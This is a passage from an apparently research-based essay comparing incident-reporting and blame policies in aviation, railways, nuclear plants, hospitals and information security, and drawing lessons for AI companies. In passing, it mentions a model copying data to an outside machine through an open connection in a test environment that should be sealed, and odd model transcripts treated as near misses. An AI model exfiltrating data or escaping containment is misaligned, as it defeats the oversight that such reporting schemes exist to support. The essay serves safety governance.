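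Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours after the reform and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The Global Aviation Information Network repeats the two annual figures, but Nørbjerg warned against comparing them. Before the reform, controllers reported only losses of separation, while the new law required them to report many other things, such as equipment failures and aircraft entering a runway without permission. A fairer comparison counts only losses of separation, which controllers reported about 15 times a year before the reform and 40 to 50 times a year two years after it.

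Reports of losses of separation, which used to get controllers prosecuted, still roughly tripled, from 15 a year to about 45. If the true number did not change, controllers had previously reported at most about a third of these events. The share was even lower if they continued to hide some after the reform, and Nørbjerg thought it unrealistic to believe that they reported everything.

According to Denmark, pilots filed more than 75 per cent more reports than they had under an older scheme, which did not protect them from journalists or prosecutors. In 2002 the Danish authority received 3,617 reports in all. About 69 per cent were in the category covering flight operations, and 24 per cent concerned air traffic control.

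Comparing reports before and after the change cannot show that immunity caused the increase, because immunity, secrecy and the fine for not reporting all began on the same day. Naviair's managers also wrote to every controller to support the scheme, and its investigators held briefings where controllers asked whether they could trust it and why they should do more paperwork. Any of these could have produced some of the extra reports. No one counted losses of separation independently, so some of the rise could also reflect more dangerous flying, although a sudden tripling would be surprising, and the twenty reports on the first day fit better with controllers having waited for permission to report.

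Swedish air traffic controllers filed about as many reports as Danish controllers without an explicit legal guarantee, which makes it harder to credit Denmark's law alone. The two countries had similar amounts of civil air traffic. Sweden's controllers filed roughly 1,000 reports a year, although the law allowed prosecutors to use those reports against them and journalists to read them. They reported because they trusted the authorities not to prosecute and the press to leave the reports alone. Such a custom is easier to break than a legal guarantee. In 2000 a Swedish television network obtained the recording of a conversation between a control tower and an aircraft that lightning had struck, and broadcast it as evidence of a dangerous failure. Nørbjerg wrote that the situation had not been dramatic, but the broadcast caused uproar among Swedish controllers.

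Reports also have to reach somebody who will compare them. In October 2001 a Scandinavian Airlines jet at Milan hit a small Cessna that had entered the runway without permission, and then crashed into a cargo building. Naviair searched its new files and found that controllers had already reported 40 unauthorised runway entries in Denmark. It set up a task force, which found that some Danish airports had ambiguous signs and lighting, as Milan had, and procedures that needed to change. The airports and controllers made most of the corrections they could. Naviair could not have done this with 15 reports a year about something else, but it set up the task force only after people had died in another country. An AI company that fixes each reported open connection separately could miss a faulty template in the same way.

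### Train crews and damaged switches

Neither ASRS nor the Danish figures establish whether more reports lead to fewer accidents. The American railways provide better evidence, because Ranney and colleagues tracked both reports and accidents for five years at each of four sites.

Railways were an unpromising place to try protecting people who reported. Managers gave orders and disciplined workers who broke safety rules. A 1908 law made an injured worker's compensation depend on how far the railway was to blame, which gave each side a financial reason to accuse the other. Federal rules relied almost entirely on punishment. A locomotive engineer who broke certain operating rules had to lose their certificate for a time, and the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, could fine a railway that let the engineer off. The regulator therefore had to suspend its own rules before a railway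 could promise immunity. It took years to find railways willing to try. Union Pacific joined in its North Platte area in 2007, Canadian Pacific in Chicago in 2008, New Jersey Transit in 2009 and Amtrak in 2011.

At each site, workers could report a "close call" to a federal agency, at first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA. Analysts interviewed the worker, removed the names and sent the report to a small review team of managers, union members and a government inspector at the same railway. The team looked for causes and proposed repairs, and senior managers decided which repairs to pay for. A written agreement between the railway, its unions and the regulator listed the events covered at each site. The agreement even protected crews who reported some rule breaches that managers would hear about anyway.

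The results varied a great deal. Ranney and colleagues disguised which site was which.

| Site | Derailments | Evidence for or against an effect | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% fewer of those due to human factors | A similar site on the same railway saw no change | Later withdrew |
| 2 | 30% fewer of the types that damaged switches cause | The rate rose again when crews stopped reporting damaged switches | Stayed |
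| 3 | 20% fewer | Not statistically significant | Stayed |
| 4 | No measurable safety benefit | Over three times as many reports per worker as any other site, often short of detail | Withdrew |

Site 1 can be compared with a similar site, whereas Denmark had no comparison. If better weather or a new federal rule had made derailments rarer at Site 1, the similar site should have improved too. Ranney and colleagues also divided derailments by the number of cars moved, because traffic had varied a lot.

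Site 2 is the most useful for an AI company, because it shows how the promise of immunity prevented accidents. A switch is the movable piece of track that sends a train one way or the other, and a train that runs through a switch set the wrong way damages it. Crews used to hide the damage by trying to repair it themselves, without training, and the next train could then derail. Once they had immunity, they called their supervisor and a qualified mechanic repaired the switch. Reporting the damage was enough to prevent these accidents, without a review team meeting or an analyst finding a pattern. An engineer who quietly closes an open connection is hiding a problem as those crews did, and leaves a similar danger in place if the model has already copied something to an outside machine.

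When Site 2's crews were not reporting damaged switches, the related derailments returned to about their old rate. Injuries were 18 per cent lower when the site was using the scheme heavily and returned to their old level when it was not. This is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because a lasting improvement in track or training would not have come and gone with the reporting. But outside events had slowed the scheme down, and those events might also have affected safety directly.

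Recorded switch damage rose at Site 2 only because crews were disclosing damage they used to hide. Managers also had to explain this rise, which some people took as proof that the scheme was making the railway worse.

Site 4 produced the most reports but achieved the least with them, so the number of reports was a misleading measure of success. Ranney and colleagues found that workers there treated the scheme as a "get out of jail free" card and wrote just enough to claim immunity, which left the review team too little detail to find causes. The workers had reasons to be guarded, since management had introduced a harsher disciplinary system during the pilot and one worker lost six months' work over an offense connected with a report. By the end, staff were less willing to report than at the start. The union left fixing the problems to management, and the initial group of senior managers responsible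 for approving fixes did not respond adequately.

The scheme also saved money on discipline. Site 3 held 39 per cent fewer disciplinary hearings than before, or 89 fewer over the whole pilot, and its staff estimated that each hearing cost about $10,000. Staff at Site 1 estimated that hearings there fell by about 90 per cent. Holding fewer hearings gave managers more time for other work, but it isn't evidence that the trains were safer, because the scheme removed the grounds for hearings.

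The derailment study offers better evidence than aviation does that protecting reporters can prevent accidents, but too little to predict by how much. Derailments fell by a statistically significant amount at two of the four sites, and all four had volunteered for a scheme that most railways avoided. The regulator paid for the evaluation, and one of its employees co-wrote it. The research centre that led the study had also helped to run the scheme. Even so, the study reported a site where the scheme failed and a result that missed significance, and it traced a plausible path from the promise of immunity to the fall in derailments at Site 2.

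Site 1 had the largest fall in derailments but later left the scheme because it was not satisfied that a national database run by NASA would keep the site and its workers anonymous. Site 4 wanted every member of a crew to report before any of them got immunity, and the national unions refused. Both were freight railways, and by 2019 almost all the remaining participants carried passengers.

In March 2023, all the largest American freight railways, known as Class I, promised to join C3RS. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes how one of them tried the scheme at three terminals. Staff doubted that their reports would stay confidential and that they were safe from discipline. The railway had planned for only twelve months, which was how long its earlier safety initiatives had lasted before it dropped them.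 Many reports gave too little detail to analyse easily. One review team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem at its terminal and corrected the terminology there. When researchers asked, the team said other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed a wider correction.

### When nuclear staff are afraid to speak

Pilots and train crews mostly need protection when they report their own mistakes. The main American rule for nuclear workers, section 50.7 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, protects those who raise concerns about the plant. Nuclear licence holders and their contractors may not dismiss an employee, or otherwise treat them worse, for taking a safety concern to their employer or the Commission. The Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule.

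The rule states that employees who raise a concern can still be disciplined for legitimate reasons, so admitting a mistake does not give them immunity. An operator who reports a valve that he left open himself is protected from punishment for reporting it, but may still be punished for leaving it open. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, described in the first section, leaves its engineers in much the same position.

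The Commission goes further than American aviation or the railways in one respect. When it believes that workers at a plant are afraid to raise concerns, it can send the company a "chilling effect letter" asking how the company will address the problem. It can do this without waiting for an accident or for proof that a manager retaliated against a particular person.

In March 2016 the Commission sent such a letter about Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. The Commission had concluded that the operations department, whose staff run the reactors from the control room, had a "chilled work environment" in which operators feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. The letter required the company to explain how it would fix this.

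A nuclear plant especially needs its operators to speak up, because they are the first to see a reactor behave oddly. The letter treated their fear as a safety problem in itself, which the company had to fix. A low number of reports can mean that a department is safe or that its staff are afraid to report, so someone has to ask them. At a nuclear plant, the regulator has the authority to do so.

### What an AI company could copy

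The FAA and the Danish parliament could make a valuable promise not to punish those who reported, because the state issued the licences and brought the prosecutions. AI engineers need no licence, and they mostly fear losing a job, a promotion or the good opinion of colleagues. A government agency can't waive those consequences, so the promise has to come from the employer.

Alaska Airlines offers a closer model than ASRS. Its scheme, which the Global Aviation Information Network describes, covers employees without an FAA certificate, because the airline cannot grant certificated staff immunity in all cases. Employees who report a mistake to the company's safety division, normally within 24 hours, are not disciplined for it. They lose this protection if they deliberately disregarded safety, committed a crime, reported late or left out important details. The requirement to include important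 details might have helped at Site 4, where people reported as little as they could.

Another of the airline's conditions undermines the promise. An employee can face discipline for a "series of errors" that shows a lack of care, and the airline counts two or more errors as a series. Managers decide each case, so an employee with one mistake on record has to guess how a manager will judge a second. The employees who make the most mistakes are often those who do the most difficult work.

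New Zealand's aviation authority tries to take action only against recklessness, but the Civil Aviation Act also makes carelessness an offence. The authority believes this is why many people in aviation hesitate to report to it, and it wants the law changed. An AI company whose safety team promises not to blame anyone should expect the same hesitation if its handbook still lists careless security breaches as misconduct. The promise can be useful without covering much misconduct. In a foreword to the network's guide, Reason wrote that when aviation organisations tried to decide which of the actions behind bad events were culpable, they judged only about 10 per cent to be so.

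A neutral recipient is harder for AI companies to reproduce. NASA can hide one pilot among the many who fly the same route, but a report about an unreleased model may point to a team of four however carefully an analyst edits it. AI companies also have commercial secrets that they would not want in a shared database, and Site 1 left the railway scheme over a milder form of this concern. A company could adopt the Danish arrangement internally by letting investigators know who filed a report but keeping the names from managers. This would sacrifice some independence because the investigators would still work for the company. Later proposals for an outside recipient of AI reports are meant to restore that independence.

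Aviation and railway workers also know what they have to report. The Danish authority gave each of its five groups of licence holders a separate list of events to report. Radar records the distance between aircraft, so two controllers will seldom disagree about whether a loss of separation occurred. An AI company could already list some events, such as a live connection in an environment that should be sealed, or a safety evaluation run on the wrong model. But nobody can yet say exactly where odd behaviour becomes a near miss, so a transcript in which a model seems to be addressing an imaginary supervisor could not go on the list. For such cases the company has to depend on people's judgement and accept reports that turn out to be nothing.

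Trust can also take years to build. One laboratory supervisor told Vijayan that the team took two or three years to stop seeing incident reports as negative. The railway researchers concluded that staff learn to trust a scheme when they see colleagues report without being punished and see problems get fixed. An AI company can speed up this process, though not skip it, by publishing its first few cases with the reporters' consent.

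The greatest difference between these industries and AI development is the regulator's role. Danish air traffic controllers risk a fine if they don't report, the railway regulator put its own inspectors on the review teams, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to the Watts Bar plant when operators were afraid to raise concerns. A railway in 2007 needed permission to forgive an employee's mistake, but an AI company does not. If the company forgives one engineer and sacks the next, though, the second can appeal only to the company's own policy, and the other engineers will learn that they can't rely on it.

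## What do hospitals show?

In one respect, hospitals are more like AI companies than airlines are. The employer usually makes the promise not to punish staff who report, and also decides what it covers. American hospitals have made such promises for more than twenty years, with less encouraging results than Denmark's.

### Better-led wards recorded more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared the drug errors detected in eight hospital nursing units with how staff rated their nurse manager and their unit. Higher ratings correlated significantly with more detected errors. Amy Edmondson, who studies how organisations learn, had expected well-run units to make fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units seemed to make over ten times as many as the worst.

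Edmondson then sent in a second researcher to interview and watch the staff, without telling him what she had found or expected to find. He found that the units' managers were very different. Some were authoritarian, and Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse who was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad" over a mistake. Others talked with staff about their own mistakes. Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that this willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences.

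The explanation is plausible and many people have since adopted it, but eight units are very few. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and one unusual ward can create or destroy it. Nobody knew how many errors each unit had really made. The units may also have done different work. In the two with the most recorded errors, some nurses said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were so toxic, and that this was why nobody was afraid to speak up. Wards that handle dangerous drugs might check doses more carefully and so catch more errors, whoever the manager is. *Effects of Learning Climate and Registered Nurse Staffing on Medication Errors* (Chang and Mark, 2010), a later and larger study, also linked error rates to how openly a unit's staff communicated, but the link seemed to depend partly on how many registered nurses the unit had.

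Edmondson found these differences between wards of the same hospital, and attributed them to groups of four to twenty people and the managers who led them. An AI company could likewise keep its promise of blameless reporting in one team and break it in another, and a company-wide average would hide the difference.

### What staff expect after a mistake

Hospitals have used a safety culture survey from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) since 2004, and it provides the best long-term record of how their staff see the response to error. In the original version, staff said whether they felt their mistakes were held against them, whether a report seemed to write up "the person" and not "the problem", and whether they worried that mistakes went into their personnel file. AHRQ combined the answers into a score for "nonpunitive response to error".

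In 2012 AHRQ had survey answers from nearly 600,000 staff at more than 1,110 hospitals. Half thought their mistakes were held against them, 54 per cent thought reports targeted the person, and nearly two-thirds worried about their personnel file, according to American Medical News (2012). About a fifth of hospitals had improved their combined score, but 16 per cent had got worse. The national score rose only from about 42 per cent in 2007 to 47 per cent in 2018. In Lean Blog's *Are Hospitals Not Getting Any Closer to Having "Just Cultures?"* (2018), management consultant Mark Graban saw little in these figures beyond ordinary fluctuation.

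The latest published figure, which looks much better, comes from different questions and a different set of hospitals. In the 2024 survey, 64 per cent of 284,036 respondents gave positive answers about the response to error, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. AHRQ had rewritten the questions, and the new score also covers whether the hospital learns from mistakes and supports the staff involved, so a hospital can raise its score without punishing anyone less. Hospitals submit their data voluntarily, and *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024) had data from only 445. AHRQ invited hospitals to submit a further round in June 2026 (HASC, *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results*, 2026).

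ECRI and The Just Culture Company have analysed two decades of the AHRQ data and collected their own data on how punitively twelve industries respond to error. ECRI's announcement of the results, *Analysis of punitive workplace cultures across industries signals improvements are still needed*, reports that 60 per cent of health care workers think their organisation responds non-punitively. ECRI also promises that committed organisations can cut punitive responses by as much as 35 per cent in a year. The announcement is partly an advertisement, because it recommends the training and advice that The Just Culture Company sells to hospitals. ECRI bought the company in 2024, and David Marx, who founded it, still runs it.

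The comparison between industries is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it puts health care among the least punitive, along with education and research laboratories. Police, ambulance services and aviation were the most punitive, yet pilots send many reports to NASA. An industry can punish errors severely and still receive plenty of reports if it protects the people who report. Vijayan's interviews in laboratories suggest that a lenient workplace can also receive very few.

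### Three hundred times as many reports

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the largest health care system in the United States. In June 1997 it began requiring its staff to report errors and harm to patients, and received about 200 reports a month, according to Relias Media's *Veterans Affairs report outlines high error rate*. *Assessing Medical Error in Health Care* (Kadzielski and Martin, 2002) recounts that the reports gave the VA more information than it had before, but far less than it wanted, so it asked an outside panel for better methods.

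The VA then set up a National Center for Patient Safety, which introduced a new system between November 1999 and August 2000. Staff could report to a confidential internal database or to NASA, which ran a separate scheme modelled on the one for pilots and removed names from the reports. Small teams of colleagues from different professions had 45 days to find the causes of an event and redesign whatever had allowed it. The system covered events that harmed patients and close calls, the VA's term for near misses, but not intentionally unsafe acts.

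The centre claimed very large increases in reporting and investigation. VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Profile* (2006) gives a 30-fold increase in reports and a 1,000-fold increase in investigations of close calls. An earlier article, *John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety Awards. System innovation* (2002), gives a 900-fold increase in reports of the close calls that could have been most serious. The yearly totals in the internal database rose almost 300-fold.

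| Fiscal year | Incidents in the database | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 257 | The VA was still introducing the system |
| 2001 | 3,944 | First full year |
| 2002 | 37,516 | The VA began grouping common events for quarterly review |
| 2003 | 51,690 | |
| 2004 | 66,995 | |
| 2005 | 74,840 | |

The largest jump came in 2002, when hospitals began logging common events such as falls, drug errors and missing patients in batches. These entries made up 58 per cent of the database over the six years. Much of the increase may therefore consist of events that hospitals had previously recorded elsewhere or not thought worth a separate report. The centre put 91 per cent of all incidents in its lowest risk category.

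The 30-fold figure is more reasonable, since 200 reports a month is 2,400 a year and the 2005 total was about 31 times that. But the VA had traditionally required reports only of events that harmed patients, so the later total counts more kinds of event, which is the problem Nørbjerg warned about in Denmark. The 1,000-fold figure refers to investigations of near misses, events that did little damage but could have done a great deal. The teams investigated 2,803 of these in six years, or fewer than 500 a year, so a 1,000-fold increase implies that the VA had previously investigated less than one a year. Going from almost none to several hundred a year is a real achievement, but expressing it as a multiple adds no useful information.

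GAO auditors learned more about why people reported when they visited four VA hospitals between 2002 and 2004. For GAO's *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004), they interviewed 81 randomly chosen doctors and nurses and over a hundred other staff. Close-call reports had been rare at one hospital, but there were 240 in the six months after its leaders told staff that safety was a priority and began offering small rewards. A nurse at one of the four hospitals reached for liquid acetaminophen and found potassium chloride concentrate, which can kill, in a similar container in the same drawer. She reported it and received a cafeteria gift certificate, and her unit got a plate of cookies. She told the auditors that she had reported it because she was a professional.

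Two of the other hospitals had opposite problems. Staff at Facility A knew the programme moderately well but did not trust it, and many told GAO that they would not report harm to a patient because they feared punishment. One described "a culture of back-stabbing". Yet Facility A had carried out 54 investigations in four years, more than any of the other three hospitals, so a high number of investigations did not mean that staff felt safe reporting. At Facility D, people trusted one another, but nobody was reporting close calls in the programme's fifth year. Even the manager who supervised the hospital's patient safety staff had not realised that close-call reports were mandatory.

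Some staff had tried to report and given up. A nurse said that reports used to come back with comments such as "This is not a near miss". A physician showed an event to the chief of staff, who said it was not a close call, and the physician told GAO that he no longer knew what the term meant. An AI researcher whose odd transcripts keep coming back marked as noise will probably become just as unsure about what to report.

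GAO's sample was too small to represent even these four hospitals, and the VA had recommended three of them as well managed. Later testimony is harder to dismiss. In 2021, after the VA had run its non-punitive programme for two decades, Julie Kroviak of the VA inspector general's office told Congress that some leaders did not consistently keep patients safe (Army Times, *VA has a broken culture regarding patient safety watchdog warns*, 2021).

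### Did just culture improve hospitals?

In *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (2018), the physician Marc Edwards tested whether just culture improves hospitals. He got answers from 270 of 457 American hospitals and compared them with public ratings of hospital quality and with the AHRQ survey. Of the 270, 211 said they had adopted just culture, and more than half thought it had done some good.

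Edwards found no association between adopting just culture and the quality ratings, and staff were as likely to expect punishment as they had been before the idea spread. Committees of clinicians review their colleagues' cases, and only 25 of the 270 hospitals counted self-reports among their three main sources of cases. Those 25 were no more likely than the rest to have adopted just culture, according to Physician's Weekly (2018). The 33 hospitals that rated just culture's effect as strongly positive had a somewhat better review process, but the same person may have answered the questions about both. Edwards advised hospital leaders to be cautious about the model until somebody proved that it worked.

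Graban answered that "adopted" could mean almost anything. A chief executive can endorse just culture and keep sacking people for errors that the system made likely, and the hospital would still count as one of the 211. *How Effectively Has a Just Culture Been Adopted?* (Tasker, Jones and Brake, 2023), a study of one hospital trust in England, supports this. The researchers interviewed doctors, medical students and managers, sat in on five of the trust's meetings, and found a gap between the policy and what people did. Edwards also had few hospitals to compare the adopters with, at most 59, and a hospital's public ratings depend on many things besides whether its staff admit mistakes.

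These replies weaken the study as evidence against protecting people who report. They do less to support just culture as a remedy, because the remedy a hospital's leaders can adopt is a policy, and about four-fifths of these hospitals had adopted one without their staff noticing much difference. If just culture works only where managers already behave well, the managers deserve much of the credit. Leaders are also badly placed to judge their own culture. In the AHRQ survey, managers' answers on punishment are about 20 per cent more favourable than those of their staff. When an AI company describes its own culture as blameless, as Anthropic has, an anonymous survey of its engineers would be better evidence than the company's description.

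### When people skip a precaution that works

Two leaders of the patient-safety movement made a different criticism. *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) accepted that most errors come from faulty systems, but argued that no-blame was the wrong approach to staff, chiefly physicians, who knowingly ignore a precaution that everyone agrees is effective. Peter Pronovost, whose checklists had reduced infections and operations on the wrong part of the body, credited the no-blame years with persuading people to disclose errors. But mistakes continued after hospitals had made their systems safer and told staff what to do, so he called for enforcement in *Preventing Medical Errors* (Claims Journal, 2009). In a blog post on the joint article, *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (Wachter, 2009), Robert Wachter wrote more bluntly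 that finding the right balance would save lives.

They made a moral and practical argument but did not test whether sanctions work. The argument is good, but it is a weaker objection to blameless reporting than it first appears. Anyone nearby can see whether a surgeon washes their hands, so a hospital that punishes those who don't loses no self-reports. But colleagues may stop mentioning each other's lapses once doing so can get someone fired. A VA nurse told GAO that writing up a close call on someone else "would be cruel".

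Wachter and Pronovost disagree with Marx about discipline for shortcuts. Marx classes most shortcuts as at-risk behaviour, and ECRI's ten steps for hospital leaders include ending discipline for both errors and at-risk behaviour. Wachter and Pronovost would discipline at least some of the people who take these shortcuts. Physicians who skip hand-washing, for example, know the rule. Marx would say that they have stopped seeing the risk. Wachter and Pronovost would reply that a person who has had the evidence explained and has a sink within reach must be aware of the risk.

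I think companies can partly reconcile the two sides by improving their systems before they punish anyone. Pronovost asked for enforcement after hospitals had improved their systems and counselled their staff. If checking that a test environment is sealed takes half an hour, people will skip the check, and punishing them mostly teaches them to hide that they did. Once the company has cut the check to a minute and logs who ran it, a person who still skips it has little excuse, and the company can find out without a confession.

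### RaDonda Vaught

RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, overrode a safeguard on a medicine cabinet and gave a patient a muscle-paralysing drug instead of a sedative. The patient died. Vaught reported the mistake promptly, as the hospital required. The hospital dismissed her eight days later, and in March 2022 a court convicted her of two felonies, one of them criminally negligent homicide. She also lost her nursing licence.

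The aviation schemes would not have protected her either, because they exclude accidents. But nurses seem to have taken the case as a lesson about errors in general, not only fatal accidents. The American Nurses Association warned that criminalising errors could discourage reporting.

Few researchers have examined whether it did. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight experienced nurses at one teaching hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought that the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. They talked about Vaught's dismissal as much as her prosecution, because she had followed the procedure and her employer had not supported her. Several pointed out that nurses override medicine cabinets every day, since they can't wait for the safeguard in an emergency.

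Some had their own reasons to keep quiet, because managers had disciplined them, or threatened to, after they reported minor mistakes that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Others had become more cautious in ways that could hurt patients, such as refusing to act on a doctor's spoken order until it appeared in the chart.

The eight volunteers answered a poster or came through an acquaintance, so their accounts of fear don't show how common it is. They were also predicting what nurses would do. No study appears to have compared the number of incident reports before and after the verdict, so the chilling effect is likely but unmeasured.

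An older survey shows how easily such evidence misleads. In 2011 the nurse Kimberly Hiatt took her own life, seven months after her drug miscalculation led to a child's death. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a survey by the Washington State Nurses Association soon afterwards, in which half the nurses felt that an error would be held against them and nearly a third hesitated to report errors. The case may not explain these results, because half of hospital staff nationwide told AHRQ much the same thing at about that time.

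In March 2024, Kentucky responded to the Vaught verdict with a law that gives health care workers immunity from prosecution for harm they cause unintentionally. The law does not protect them from being fired. Vaught was fired before she was prosecuted, and an engineer is more likely to be fired than prosecuted.

Pressure to punish comes from staff as well as from managers and prosecutors. Kadzielski and Martin describe a 2001 survey by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in which more than half of the executives and staff, except pharmacists, thought that people who made fatal or repeated mistakes should be disciplined or dismissed. Nurses were the most likely to think so. Marx spent years arguing against judging people by outcomes in this way, but the view was common among those most exposed to such judgement.

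### Fear, paperwork and reports that nobody answers

Most near misses in hospitals probably go unreported. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, a 2026 survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, found that 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the past year, and only 31 per cent of those nurses had formally reported any. The nurses gave the numbers they had seen and reported in ranges, such as two to five. If we take a value near the middle of each range, they reported about one near miss in five. This estimate is rough because people forget, and two nurses may have seen the same near miss.

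Researchers who study why hospital staff don't report incidents have usually ranked fear first. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles that mentioned barriers to reporting a total of 748 times. Fear of adverse consequences accounted for 161 mentions, the reporting process for 110, and the nature of the incident for 92. Another review, *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, also found that fear was the main barrier among hospital nurses.

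The word covers several different things, however. Of the 161 mentions, only ten concerned damage to the person's career, such as losing a job. Thirty concerned lawsuits, 24 blame, 22 the judgement of others and 12 relationships with colleagues and patients. An employer that promises not to sack someone still can't guarantee that colleagues will think as well of them as before. The counts also measure how often authors wrote about a barrier, not how often it stopped somebody from reporting.

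When researchers ask staff to choose from a list of barriers to reporting, time is often the most common choice. In *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, 45 per cent of about 5,800 junior doctors said that reporting took time, and 32 per cent did not know what they were supposed to report. Ten per cent complained of getting no feedback, and only 6 per cent thought they would be punished. Doctors who had filed a report before were more likely than the others to complain about time and feedback and slightly less likely to expect punishment, apparently because of that experience.

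*Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* found that the lack of feedback discouraged 31 per cent of staff from reporting errors, and long, complicated forms discouraged 30 per cent. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, by contrast, between 50 and 60 per cent of nurses in the Saudi city of Jeddah agreed that they would rather not report a drug error than face blame, their manager's reaction or punishment.

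Part of the disagreement must come from who was answering. Nurses rank below doctors and are usually the last to handle a drug before the patient gets it, so they have more to fear. The form of the question also matters. It is easier to tick a box that says "too busy" than one that says "afraid", and easier still to agree with a statement about fear that a researcher has already written. Often the same person is both too busy and afraid. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* summarises an English study in which mental health staff named time as the biggest barrier, but many also believed that reports were mainly for deciding whom to blame.

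Fear may still be important despite the Japanese figures. Paperwork discourages all kinds of reports, perhaps trivial ones most, because few people will spend half an hour on something that hardly seems worth reporting. Fear probably discourages people most when they have done something embarrassing or dangerous, and an organisation particularly needs to hear about those events. Six per cent of doctors could be withholding a large share of them. This is a guess, because none of these surveys matched people's reasons to the events they hadn't reported.

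Reducing the fear of punishment does not remove the other obstacles to reporting. *Learning in radiation oncology* describes a radiotherapy department that introduced a new reporting system and surveyed its staff in 2019 and 2021. Its radiation therapists became less afraid of punishment, and the share of staff who saw no barrier to reporting rose from 34 to 43 per cent. The most common complaint was still that reporting took too long, and the share of staff who made it rose slightly, from 31 to 35 per cent.

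Hospitals could deal with some of this cheaply. In *Beyond the report*, a 2026 study of maternity services, staff described complicated forms, trouble logging in and no protected time for writing reports. One midwife had filled in many reports over the years, often adding recommendations in the box provided, and could not recall ever getting a reply.

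## What do computer security and software engineering show?

Security staff at an AI company usually follow standards that require the company to discipline people who break its rules. Many of its engineers trained at software firms where the person who caused an outage helps write the report on it and is not disciplined. An open connection in a test environment concerns both groups because it is both a breach of security policy and an ordinary configuration mistake.

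### Where the duty to punish comes from

The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* gives the text of one of them, PS-8, which requires an organisation to have "a formal sanctions process" for people who fail to comply with its security and privacy policies. When the organisation starts that process against someone, it must tell designated staff who the person is and the reason, within a time limit it sets itself. FedRAMP approves cloud services for US government agencies and includes PS-8 in its baselines for three classes of service, so an AI company that sells to those agencies may well have to meet it.

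PS-8 prescribes no penalty. TAMU-CC's *PS-8 Personnel Sanctions*, a Texas university's version of the control, explains that the sanctions process can be part of an organisation's general personnel policy. A company with a just culture could therefore comply, since it still punishes recklessness. It must circulate an employee's name only once formal sanctions begin, so it need not do so for a slip that ends in coaching.

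ISO/IEC 27001 (ISO, 2022), the international standard for managing information security, requires organisations to set up a disciplinary process for people who violate security policy and to tell staff about it, unless they can justify leaving out this control (6.4). The standard also requires a channel for reporting security events. An organisation that fails to meet one of the standard's requirements has to consider what caused the failure and whether similar failures exist elsewhere, which is much of what a postmortem involves.

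The companion guidance, ISO/IEC 27002, gives an engineer a better idea of what to expect. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), an identical national edition, recommends a graduated response that depends on how serious the breach and its consequences were, whether it was intentional, whether it was a first offence, and whether the person had been properly trained. The list does not include self-reporting, though organisations may add other factors. The guidance also recommends that staff report human errors and breaches of policy, so an engineer who follows it may supply evidence for their own disciplinary case. Considering consequences also means judging people partly by outcome, which Marx opposed.

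Under the Privacy Rule, part of the US health privacy rules known as HIPAA, hospitals and insurers "must have and apply appropriate sanctions" against staff who break privacy policy, and must document those sanctions (eCFR, *Administrative requirements*). The rule exempts protected whistleblowing. A separate Security Rule places a similar duty on contractors, which could include an AI company that processes patient records for a hospital. The regulator's newsletter, HHS's *How Sanction Policies Can Support HIPAA Compliance* (2023), leaves the penalty to the employer. The penalty can range from a warning to dismissal and can depend on the violation's severity, the intent behind it and whether it was part of a pattern.

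An employer that forgives everyone could break the rule, which requires it to apply sanctions as well as have them. HHS describes two investigations that it settled in 2017 and 2018. In one, an organisation had disclosed a patient's information in press releases to fifteen media outlets and reporters, and was apparently slow to document how it sanctioned the staff responsible. In the other, someone allegedly gave a reporter information about a patient, and the employer allegedly failed to apply appropriate sanctions. Neither case involved a mistake that someone had admitted. A warning might be enough for such a mistake, but the employer should keep the record for at least six years, which could worry an engineer more than the warning.

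None of these rules gives credit for self-reporting, but they all allow employers to give it. In terms of the earlier inequality, they require a sanction *S* for at least some breaches but let the employer choose *k*, the share of *S* that a person who confesses still bears. A company that punishes confessed slips as severely as concealed ones has therefore chosen to do so.

### Do sanctions make staff more careful?

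HHS supports its belief in deterrence with a statement from the government's own 2003 rule-making. Researchers have since tested that belief many times, and *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies with 10,547 observations. Employees were somewhat more likely to comply with security policy if they expected harsher formal punishment (a correlation of 0.29) or thought punishment more certain (0.33). Squaring these correlations shows that expected severity could account for about 8 per cent of the differences in compliance, and expected certainty for about 11 per cent.

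These links are modest and may not be causal. The studies mostly asked people what they believed about punishment and how they behaved, or would behave in an imaginary situation. Conscientious employees may both follow the rules more and know the disciplinary policy better. Trang and Brendel left out results from experiments that manipulated the threat of punishment, which would have been better evidence of cause. The link with certainty of punishment was also much weaker in countries where people are less willing to accept unequal power, such as the United States (0.29, against 0.56 elsewhere).

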